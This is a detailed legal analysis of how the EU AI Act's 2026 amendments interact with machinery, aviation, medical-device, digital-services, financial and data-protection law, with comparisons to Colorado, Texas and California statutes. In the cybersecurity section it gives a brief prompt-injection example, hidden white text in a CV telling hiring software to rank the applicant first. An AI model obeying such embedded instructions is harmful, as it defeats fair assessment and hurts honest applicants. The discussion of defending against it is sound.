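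After that date, protection depends on the Commission. Under Recital 42, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delegated act should apply by August 2028 "to avoid a legal gap". The final text obliges the Commission to adopt the machinery rules, although *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026), a summary from the British technology law association SCL, describes the Commission only as able to adopt them. The final text doesn't provide for what happens if the Commission is late.

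The AI Act's own duties would still not apply, because Article 2(2) already excludes them. A lift's AI would have to meet the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight, but the robot's would not. The move to Section B would have caused this protective gap.

The Commission has less time than it appears, because its act must first pass a period for objections. Once the Commission notifies them of the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, have two months to object. Either can extend that period by two months, and an objection from either stops the act. To allow for an extension, the Commission would have to finish by the start of April 2028, and manufacturers would need the text much earlier to change their designs.

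Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's technical standards until machinery standards for AI exist. This helps companies show they meet the new requirements, but it does not oblige anyone to follow the standards before the Commission has written those requirements.

The Commission has missed a deadline like this before. The EU's 2012 regulation on biocides required it to adopt delegated acts by December 2013 with criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. It did not, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017, but the regulation had included interim criteria to apply until then. A similar sentence in the machinery clause, keeping the AI Act's duties in place until the delegated act applied, would have prevented the gap.

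### Aviation

The original AI Act placed aircraft in Section B and required the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account in certain aviation rules. The 2026 amendment extends this duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation, including those on air operations and aerodromes. According to the recitals, the change is a technical correction.

The duty for aviation is weaker than the one for machinery. The Commission must take the requirements "into account", which leaves it free to consider a requirement and reject it, and it has no deadline. The list of requirements also omits quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reporting. But a gap is less likely in aviation than in most sectors, because the law already requires certification before an aircraft flies, and the sector has specialist authorities and long-established accident reporting.

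### Which components count as safety components

The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, which reduces the number of products with high-risk AI without moving them between lists. The old definition covered anything that fulfilled a safety function or whose failure endangered people or property, but it didn't define a safety function. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property.

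The amendment excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. A further paragraph reverses this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. Without that paragraph, a company could avoid the high-risk duties by describing a safety system as a convenience.

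In a lift, AI that detects someone in the doorway is a safety component, while AI that decides which lift to send is not, because its failure only makes people wait. Software that predicts when the brakes need maintenance is harder to classify. Its maker may sell it as a way to save on service visits, but if the building's operator then checks the brakes less often, a wrong prediction could injure someone, so the software should count as a safety component. However, the maker is the first to judge this, and the Act does not require it to document its reasons, although it does require this of a provider that decides its Annex III system is not high-risk.

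The high-risk rules may no longer cover some AI systems whose failure would damage only property. The definition still mentions property, but the paragraph that brings systems back under these rules refers only to health and safety. AI that makes a boiler more efficient, and whose failure could flood a house without hurting anyone, may therefore be outside the rules.

The definition also affects machinery, because the Commission's delegated act will cover only AI that is high-risk under the Act. If a robot's software is not a safety component, neither law will impose the new AI requirements on it, but general machinery law will still apply.

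### The dispute over medical devices

In March 2026 the European Parliament proposed moving every law in Section A to Section B, but member states refused. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note from the presidency, which negotiates for the member states, warned that the move would leave medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery "largely exempted" from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. It also predicted inconsistent supervision, fragmented law and less legal certainty. The presidency proposed alternatives, including the narrower definition of a safety component and the equivalence test for AI in regulated products. It also asked governments whether they would accept moving some laws, such as the one on machinery, if these alternatives did not satisfy Parliament. The final deal moved machinery and left the rest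 in Section A.

Supporters of the sectoral approach argue that people who understand a product should regulate the AI in it. A machinery inspector knows how a robot can injure people and what happens when it stops suddenly. Manufacturers would also prefer to follow one set of rules and deal with one assessor. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that specialists in medical regulation at a Barcelona conference called for a simpler framework for AI in healthcare products.

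Under Section A, the product's usual assessor can already check the AI requirements, if it has the necessary competence, and the product's usual authority enforces them. Moving a product to Section B therefore mainly removes the AI requirements themselves. This saves work where they overlap with product law, but recital 37 of the amendment describes them as complementing product law "without duplicating" it. They deal with bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on the model, which older product laws often do not cover in detail.

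The presidency's objection about fragmentation applies most strongly to companies that supply several sectors. A company might sell the same person-detecting camera to makers of robots, lifts and cars. The lift maker needs evidence that satisfies the AI Act, the robot maker will need evidence that satisfies the delegated act, and the car maker has to follow vehicle law. If the three sets of requirements diverge, the supplier has more paperwork than before, and authorities may not learn of a fault that another authority has discovered.

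Medical devices could still move to Section B. In December 2025 the Commission proposed this change in a separate reform of the device regulations. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. Member states have their own position. Parliament and the Council must agree on a text after the vote, so devices remain in Section A for now.

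TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warns that exceptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. In *Medizinprodukte*, it also sees safety gaps in the member states' position. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable because the reform also changes device law. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal relaxes the classification of certain devices and ends fixed five-year recertification. The case for relying on device law is weaker if that law will soon require less.

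Reclassification could remove AI Act duties even if devices stayed in Section A. If software for reading X-rays moved to a class in which its maker could assess it without a third party, it would no longer be high-risk as a product.

If cancer-detection software were taken out of the AI Act, device law would still require clinical evidence, risk management and incident reporting. Hospitals using the software would no longer have the Act's deployer duties, such as assigning trained people to oversee it. The detailed rules on whether training data represent the patients would also no longer apply unless device law adopted them. Emergency triage software would stay high-risk because Annex III lists it separately.

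### Exempting a body or exempting an activity

US states often exempt organisations where the EU exempts products. Virginia's 2021 privacy law lets people opt out of profiling used for significant decisions, including loans. But it exempts financial institutions covered by the federal financial privacy law, so it doesn't help most people whose bank refuses them a loan. It also exempts hospitals and insurers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Oregon's privacy law exempts health data that HIPAA protects, but not the hospitals that hold it.

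Colorado has tried both methods. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and healthcare. Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

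| Who makes the decision | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Exempt in everything it does | Exempt in insurance, covered as an employer |
| Hospital under HIPAA | Exempt only for low-risk care recommendations that a health professional must carry out | Exempt from most duties, covered as an employer |
| Bank | Exempt if its regulator's AI rules are at least as strict | Covered, with an allowance for federal credit notices |

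Colorado's 2024 AI Act treated an insurer as fully compliant if it was subject to a state statute on algorithms and unfair discrimination in insurance. That statute does not cover hiring, so if an insurer's software rejected a job applicant, neither law's duties applied. General discrimination law still applied, but it gave the applicant no right to learn that software was involved. The 2026 Act fixes this by exempting insurers only "in the practice of insurance" and stating that their employment decisions are covered.

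The enacted text of Colorado's new AI law widens the exemption for hospitals. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) points out that the old law exempted many of the organisations whose decisions it was meant to regulate, and describes the new one as removing the exemptions for finance and healthcare. That is correct for banks and credit unions, but not for hospitals. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) lists bodies covered by HIPAA and medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) among the key exceptions.

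Suppose a Denver hospital uses software to decide who sees a specialist, and the software wrongly refuses a patient. Another organisation covered by the Act would owe the patient an explanation within thirty days, a chance to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, human review. The hospital owes only a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. HIPAA protects the confidentiality of the patient's records but doesn't require the hospital to explain the decision. The patient can still sue for discrimination or malpractice, if they find out what happened. Decisions on financial assistance carry fuller disclosure duties. The exemption covers only healthcare providers operating from within Colorado, so an online clinic in Texas could owe the same patient more than the hospital does.

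The exemption for medical devices has changed in a similar way. The 2024 Act exempted AI that a federal agency had approved, cleared or otherwise authorised, or that met federal standards at least as strict as the Act's own. The 2026 Act exempts any device subject to FDA oversight, including the many low-risk devices that the FDA doesn't review before sale. It also omits the 2024 Act's requirement that anyone claiming an exemption prove that it applied.

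Exempting whole organizations lets a small clinic tell at once whether it is exempt, without having lawyers classify each piece of software. But Colorado already gives up some of that simplicity by covering hospitals as employers, and it could have covered decisions about access to care in the same way.

Bank customers are now covered by the law, but they have gained less than the table suggests because Colorado removed its strongest duties at the same time. According to Ropes & Gray, the removed duties include the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. A customer whose bank uses a biased lending model gains notices and a possible human review, but the new Act does not require the bank to check the model for bias beforehand.

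## When compliance with one law counts as compliance with another

Under deemed compliance, a company still has a duty under one law, A, but is treated as having met it if it meets a similar duty under another law, B. This saves the company from doing the same work twice, and nobody loses protection if B demands as much as A. But people do lose protection if B covers fewer risks, fewer people or fewer stages of a product's life, or if B's regulator doesn't check whether companies protect what A was written to protect.

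When a clause treats compliance with law A as compliance with law B, its wording determines how firmly it binds the regulator. If the clause creates a presumption, the regulator can usually rebut it with evidence that the company did not do what law A required. If it deems the company compliant, the regulator usually cannot rely on such evidence and can only argue that the company failed one of the clause's conditions. If it provides a defence, the regulator can still bring a case, and the company must then prove the defence.

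### Cybersecurity

An employer might install software on its own computers to rank job applications. An applicant could hide a line of white text in a CV telling the software to rank it first. If the trick works, a better candidate could miss the interview. From December 2027, Article 15 of the AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to guard against this where appropriate. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, mentions "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

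The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software, sets its own requirements in Annex I (available on EUR-Lex), including access controls, security updates and protection of data against unauthorised changes. Hidden text in a CV need not breach any of these, because nobody gained unauthorised access and the CV arrived as the applicant wrote it.

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Prighter's *High-risk AI systems*, requires more than meeting Annex I. The maker's declaration of conformity, in which it certifies that the product meets EU law, must also demonstrate the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. Without this condition, honest applicants would lose protection. A recital adds that the maker's risk assessment should cover attacks specific to AI. The maker therefore has to deal with hidden text under either law,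 and avoids only a second round of paperwork. Article 12 does not extend to accuracy or robustness, so a maker whose software misreads honest CVs cannot rely on it.

The European Union repeated this rule in the AI Act in 2026, as Article 42(3). The new paragraph refers to the conditions in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, and according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, it only makes the existing rule easier to find. It does not apply to software outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so providers of that software must meet Article 15 of the AI Act directly.

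The weak point is that makers of hiring software assess their own compliance, and Article 12 generally extends the same procedure to cybersecurity. An authority can later dispute a maker's declaration, and the software loses its deemed compliance if the declaration did not demonstrate the required protection. But neither law specifies how much evidence is needed to demonstrate it. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* that the partial alignment of the two laws leaves them open to interpretation. Even so, a gap is unlikely here, and the Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to fix security flaws, normally for at least five years.

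### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 regulates online services that carry or index other people's content. The European Commission designates those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as very large platforms or search engines, which must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118*, designated services that embed an AI model are presumed to fulfil the "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified in such models".

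At first this mattered only for AI built into an older service. In October 2025 the Commission indicated that large models could fall under the DSA if a designated service integrated them, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. X had already built the chatbot Grok into its platform, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks.

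The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that this was a first for an AI chatbot. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) calls ChatGPT "a hybrid service" and gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

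It is unclear how much of ChatGPT those duties cover. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) gives the example of an election, where the DSA should cover a request for the names of local candidates but perhaps not a conversation about whom to vote for. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users are only part of its EU user base. They compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. But they see a case for including the chat function, because the DSA requires a service to assess its "related systems" too.

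The Commission could have chosen the platform label, which brings duties to moderate content. But platform law also shields companies from liability for what their users upload, and Stan argues that the label would have implied that a chatbot's answers are someone else's content.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the largest models to test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. Only the duty to assess and reduce risks has a close counterpart in the DSA. The other duties, and the requirement to publish a summary of training data, should therefore still apply however the presumption of compliance is read.

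The presumption could cover the whole model or only its use in search, and this determines how much of the duty to assess risks also remains. The table assumes that it covers the whole model.

| Harm | Does the DSA assessment cover it? | Duty to assess it if the presumption covers the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| A web search in ChatGPT returns the wrong election candidates | Yes | Remains, under the DSA |
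| ChatGPT misleads a voter in conversation, without searching | Only if the chat function is a related system | Uncertain |
| ChatGPT explains in conversation how to grow a dangerous virus | Perhaps, as a risk to public security, if the chat function is a related system | Uncertain |
| Another company's app gives the same explanation using the same model | No | None |
| The model causes damage while OpenAI is testing it before release | No | None |

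The DSA regulates a service, while the AI Act regulates a model that many services may use, so the wider reading would make the two bottom rows protective gaps. That reading is probably wrong, because Recital 118 applies only "to the extent" that a service embeds the model, which excludes other companies' apps and use before release. No article of the AI Act contains the presumption, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble is no ground for departing from an act's actual provisions. OpenAI's duty to assess its models therefore remains in force.

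Enforcement is a more realistic worry. The exception to the presumption applies once somebody has identified a risk the DSA does not cover, but the main way to find one is to assess the model, which is a duty the provider is presumed to have met. If officials relied on the DSA assessment first, they might not notice what it left out. The 2026 amendment makes this more likely for AI systems in very large services. It puts those systems under the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, but a recital makes the DSA's assessments and audits "the first point of entry". The AI Office can still investigate and penalise breaches afterwards.

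The same recital allows officials to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the DSA team learned that a safety filter fails in long conversations and the company did not agree to share the evidence, the AI Office would have to request it again under its own powers or wait for the published risk assessment. The first designated platforms published their assessments about fifteen months after the duty began. On that schedule, ChatGPT's would appear in spring 2028, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the model by then.

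Officials may also be tempted to apply the presumption to high-risk systems. LinkedIn, for example, is a designated platform, and if it uses AI to rank job applicants, that system is high-risk. A DSA assessment covers broad effects on users and need not measure how accurately the system ranks applicants. The presumption covers only "corresponding" duties, which should exclude the accuracy requirement, but the recital doesn't list those duties.

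The DSA does add some protection. Stan puts its maximum fine at 6% of worldwide revenue, twice the AI Act's limit for general-purpose models. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. People are better off with both laws than with either alone, provided that officials don't treat one law's assessment as a substitute for the other's.

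### Banks and insurers

The AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness or prices their life or health insurance. Two clauses let financial firms meet some of the resulting duties by complying with financial law, and the 2026 amendment left both unchanged.

Under Article 17(4) of the AI Act, a firm that provides its own system is treated as meeting its duty to have a quality management system if it follows the internal governance rules in financial law. The firm must still set up three elements of that system separately: risk management, monitoring after the system enters use, and procedures for reporting serious incidents. Under Article 26(5), a firm that uses a high-risk system is treated as meeting its duty to monitor the system if it follows those same governance rules.

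Financial governance rules exist mainly to keep firms solvent, and a lending model can be good for a bank's solvency while treating applicants badly. For example, a model might refuse most freelance translators because their income is irregular. If many of them would have repaid, the bank loses a little business, but its loans remain safe. A supervisor checking the bank's financial health has little reason to object, whereas the AI Act is also meant to protect the translators.

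Article 17(4) of the AI Act lets banks meet most of the Act's quality management requirements by complying with the governance rules in financial law. This applies only to the management system, so the model itself must still meet the Act's requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight. Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 lending guidelines, banks should also detect and prevent bias in automated models. But where financial law requires less than the Act, banks might not have to keep the written procedures the Act requires on matters such as testing and data management.

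Article 26(5) is harder to interpret. Its first subparagraph requires a firm to monitor the system, tell the provider and the authorities if it seems to present a risk, stop using it in that case, and report serious incidents. The clause for financial firms covers "the monitoring obligation" in that subparagraph. On a narrow reading, a bank that discovers its scoring software is rejecting people because of a data error must still suspend it and warn the provider. On a wide reading, the bank need only follow its own governance rules, and other banks might keep using the faulty software. The narrow reading fits the words better, because warning somebody is different from monitoring.

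Neither clause has an exception for risks that financial law misses. A bank loses its deemed compliance if an authority shows that it broke its governance rules, but not if the authority shows only that those rules were inadequate. These clauses are therefore more rigid than the other two. National financial supervisors normally enforce the AI Act for these firms, so the same officials would have to look for harm to applicants as well as danger to the bank.

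The European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions. This eases concern about conflicts between the laws, but consistent laws can still protect different people. The comparison did not cover insurers, whose governance rules come from a separate law, Solvency II.

### Defences and equivalent reporting in the United States

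Under Texas's TRAIGA, a company isn't liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised risk framework. The act names the generative AI framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and accepts other nationally or internationally recognised ones. The defence applies in actions brought by the state attorney general, who alone can enforce TRAIGA, and does not determine the outcome of injury claims under other laws.

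NIST's framework is voluntary and describes how to find, measure and manage risks. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept, so following the framework does not show that a system is safe or fair. TRAIGA's defence also doesn't expressly require a company to have corrected the violation. Suppose a manager at a Houston letting company that follows the framework deliberately set its software to reject applicants from certain countries, and an internal review discovered this. The company could plead the defence even if it had left the setting on. The rejected applicants could still sue under federal fair housing law, so they would not lose protection. A protective gap would open only for conduct that TRAIGA alone prohibits.

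Colorado's 2024 AI Act, since replaced, had a stricter version. The company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation, and that it followed either both NIST's framework and an international standard, or an alternative at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own requirements. Texas does give companies sixty days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue, which may have much the same effect when the attorney general already knows about the violation.

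California's SB 53 has more safeguards to ensure equivalence. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting only if its standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must withdraw the designation if they no longer are. A developer that tells the office it will follow the designated federal standard counts as complying with the state's reporting rules as long as it meets that standard. If it fails to do so, it violates SB 53 and California can penalise it, so even voluntary federal guidance would become enforceable against a developer that chose to follow it.

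California would still lose its guarantee of being told about incidents, because the federal standard need not require reports to the state. If a model helped someone attack a California water company, a federal agency might know about it days before the state's emergency officials did. The clause covers only incident reporting, so SB 53's duties to publish safety frameworks and protect whistleblowers would still apply.

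### What companies save

The case for these clauses is strongest for small companies. Graux and colleagues argue that smaller firms feel the cumulative burden of EU digital law more than multinationals do. The Cyber Resilience Act's clause lets a small software maker document its encryption and updates once for both laws.

Recital 118 helps only companies whose services are large enough to be designated under the DSA, and these companies can most easily afford a second assessment. It may also save them little work. MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem* explains that the DSA and the AI Act cover adjacent risks with different methods, so one report could satisfy both laws only if it included most of the analysis that each requires. OpenAI, for example, could reuse its evidence on election misinformation but would still need separate tests of whether its model can help someone make a weapon.

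A law can save companies work by letting them reuse evidence they prepared for another law, without treating the second duty as met. Under the amended Article 27 of the AI Act, a deployer preparing a fundamental rights assessment may copy in the relevant parts of its data protection assessment, but must still assess anything those parts don't cover.

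## AI law and data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018 and covers nearly every AI system that makes decisions about people. Under Article 2(7), the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR or three related laws, including the Law Enforcement Directive on police use of personal data. The same paragraph makes exceptions for Articles 4a and 59 of the Act, which permit uses of personal data that the GDPR would otherwise restrict.

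The GDPR normally bars an organisation from using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. Article 59 of the AI Act makes an exception for sandboxes, programmes in which a company develops an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. In a sandbox, a developer may reuse lawfully collected data to build a system that serves a substantial public interest in fields such as health, energy or transport. For example, it could train a tumour detector on scans that a hospital took to treat its patients. The developer must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the data in an isolated environment and delete them when it leaves the sandbox. It may not use them for any decision about the people they describe. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to open a sandbox, a year later than the Act originally required, so few developers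 can use this exception yet.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

The GDPR prohibits the use of certain sensitive data, including data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. This makes some kinds of discrimination hard to detect. Suppose a bank's lending model refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants. Only someone who knows the applicants' ethnicity can discover that it refused 57 of the 100 who belong to a minority and 243 of the other 900, which is less than half the rate. Hiding ethnicity from the model doesn't solve the problem, because postcodes and surnames can stand in for it. Nor do the refusal rates alone prove that the model is unfair. The bank would also have to check whether minority borrowers repay more often than other borrowers with the same score, and for that it again needs to know who they are. (Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list,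 so the bank could already run these tests for women or older people.)

Collecting the data is itself risky. A list of customers by ethnicity can leak, and a future owner of the bank or a future government may want it for another purpose. Article 4a therefore attaches six conditions.

Under Article 4a, a bank may use ethnicity data only if it could not detect and correct the bias using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. Banks can often meet this condition, because synthetic applicant data shows how a model treats a minority only if it is based on real information about that minority. A maker of face recognition software has a weaker case, because it can pay volunteers to pose for photographs with their explicit consent and then doesn't need Article 4a.

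The next two conditions concern security. The bank must use technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art protection, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. It must also document access and restrict it to authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality.

The fourth condition bars any other party from receiving or accessing the data, which could prevent bias from being corrected. A bank that buys its lending model can discover the bias, but usually only the maker can retrain the model, and the bank is not allowed to send the maker the data. The bank could send totals, such as the 57 refusals in 100, but these may not be enough. It is also unclear whether a small lender may hire an outside auditor. The GDPR does not treat a contractor who follows the lender's instructions as a third party, but Article 4a refers to "other parties", which might include such a contractor.

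The bank must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects customers, but if an applicant sues two years later, it may be impossible to repeat the test. The bank must also explain in its GDPR records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 4a is a narrower exception than its mention in Article 2(7) suggests. The GDPR lets legislators permit the use of sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest, and a recital of the 2026 amendment declares bias detection to be such a reason. All the GDPR's other duties still apply, so the bank also needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data and must tell applicants about it.

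### What the data protection authorities changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending this permission from providers of high-risk systems to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, under a looser standard. The proposal drew a joint response in January 2026 from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions.

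*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supports the extension in principle. It accepts that undetected bias may harm more people than the testing does, and that no list of high-risk systems can include every system that treats people unfairly. But it warns that companies could abuse the permission if they were allowed to use it too freely, and it recommends several limits.

| What the authorities asked for | Final text of Article 4a |
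|---|---|
| A standard of strict necessity for everyone (the Commission had proposed "necessary", or "necessary and proportionate") | Adopted |
| Only biases that affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination | Adopted |
| Examples of lower-risk systems that justify the extension | One, in a recital: software that assesses applications for public permits or licences |
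| Clarity on whether companies outside the high-risk rules must look for bias | They may, but have no obligation |
| Only cases in which the possible harm is serious enough | No such threshold |

Member states had already restored strict necessity in their negotiating position, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. The missing threshold leaves some room for the abuse that the authorities feared. A music streaming service might argue that biased recommendations affect musicians' right to equal treatment, and collect data on their ethnicity to investigate. It would still have to prove strict necessity, and the EDPB and EDPS expect data protection authorities to be the main supervisors of such processing.

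The lack of an obligation to test for bias may matter more. A town council that uses software to score licence applications is now allowed to test it for ethnic bias, but some councils will choose not to, because finding bias would create evidence against them. An applicant can still sue for discrimination, but the case is harder to prove without test results.

### The proposal to amend the GDPR

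The Commission published a separate proposal to amend the GDPR on the same day as its proposal to amend the AI Act, but the GDPR proposal has moved much more slowly. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The proposal has drawn more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Once Parliament has a position, it must negotiate a common text with the Council, so the GDPR still applies unchanged in December 2026.

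Draft Article 88c would confirm that a company may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of "legitimate interest". The company does not need consent, but it must weigh its interest against those of the people whose data it uses. Many AI developers already rely on this ground. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the Council's version, renumbered Article 88bis, writes a disputed practice into law and keeps the weighing of interests.

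The privacy group noyb fears much worse. In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder Max Schrems calls the text "digital expropriation", and the group argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail. This probably goes too far, since the article refers to a ground in the GDPR that includes weighing those interests against the interests of the people affected. But noyb is right that the Council's safeguards add little, because they refer to existing duties and an existing right to object. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, whereas under the existing right a company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. People who have never used a chatbot also may not know they have anything to object to.

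Draft Article 9(2)(k) would create an exception for sensitive data that end up in training material. Unlike Article 4a of the AI Act, it would not permit a company to gather such data on purpose. Cornelißen explains that, in the Council's version, the data may be present only incidentally. A company that finds them must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

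Today, someone whose medical history appears on an old web forum can argue that a developer had no right to copy it into its training data. Under the exception, the developer would be at fault only if it collected the history deliberately or mishandled it after finding it. But no developer can check billions of web pages for every mention of an illness, so the present ban is widely broken and seldom enforced. A duty that companies can meet might protect people better, if authorities checked how thoroughly the companies searched for such data.

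In the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia raised a different objection, that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. The exception would lift the ban for a company that trained an AI model on the forum, but not for one that analysed it with ordinary statistics. In other comments to the Council, a government asked for more joint discussion of the draft GDPR exceptions and Article 4a. That would have been sensible, because the same company may rely on several of these provisions for the same data.

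The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council kept the existing wording but added an article on pseudonymised data. Under that article, such data would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from them. A developer that bought pseudonymised hospital records could then train on them outside the GDPR. The patients would have no right of access or erasure against the developer, though the hospital would keep its GDPR duties.

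### A refused loan

Ilse, a freelance translator, applies online for a business loan of €8,000. A credit agency scores how likely she is to repay, the bank's software compares the score with a cut-off, and she receives a refusal within seconds.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Under Article 15, anyone who faces such a decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

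Neither right would help Ilse much if only the bank's action counted as a decision. The agency could reply that it only calculated a number, and the bank doesn't know how the agency reached it. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this situation in *SCHUFA* (2023), after Germany's largest credit agency had refused to tell a rejected borrower how it weighted the data behind a score. The Court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because a narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection.

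*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled how much a credit agency must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the agency's automated check found her a poor credit risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. The agency might, for instance, show how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it claimed that a trade secret prevented this, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.

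So Ilse can find out from the agency that her irregular monthly income lowered her score, and by roughly how much. She can ask for a human to reconsider the refusal, and she can claim compensation if a breach of the GDPR caused her damage.

Article 86 of the AI Act also provides a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide this right, so it adds nothing for Ilse as long as the GDPR gives her an explanation.

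Article 86 of the AI Act helps Ilse more if a loan officer genuinely weighs the score against her accounts and then refuses the loan. Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply in that case, because a machine didn't make the decision alone, whereas Article 86 requires only that the bank based its decision on the system's output. If Ilse were borrowing as a consumer, EU consumer credit law would also entitle her to an explanation and a human review, under rules that took effect in November 2026.

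The table compares the two rights, assuming that the bank counts as the deployer.

| How the bank refused Ilse | GDPR today | Article 86 if the GDPR right did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| An AI score decided, from a system first marketed after 2 December 2027 | Explanation, human review, right to contest | Explanation only |
| An AI score decided, from an older system with an unchanged design | The same | Nothing |
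| A simple formula decided that does not count as AI | The same | Nothing |
| A fraud filter rejected the application | The same | Nothing, because the list excludes fraud detection |
| A loan officer weighed an AI score with other evidence | Probably no explanation of the logic | Explanation, if the system is new enough |

The second row follows from the exemption for systems already on the market, which covers the duties of both their makers and the companies that use them. Banks can keep a scoring model for many years, so Article 86 is a poor substitute for the GDPR in the cases where a rejected borrower is most likely to need one. Article 86 is also harder to enforce, because the AI Act's list of fines for breaches of operators' duties does not include it and each member state sets its own penalty.

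How much of her GDPR right Ilse might lose depends on the negotiations. The Commission proposed turning Article 22 from a right into a list of cases in which companies may automate decisions. It also proposed that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objects that this abandons a general ban. Ilse would lose less than this objection suggests, because she could still demand a human review afterwards, but she could no longer argue that the bank should have given her application to one of its staff from the start. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, found that the Council's first compromise text had apparently removed the change, though Parliament could still support it.

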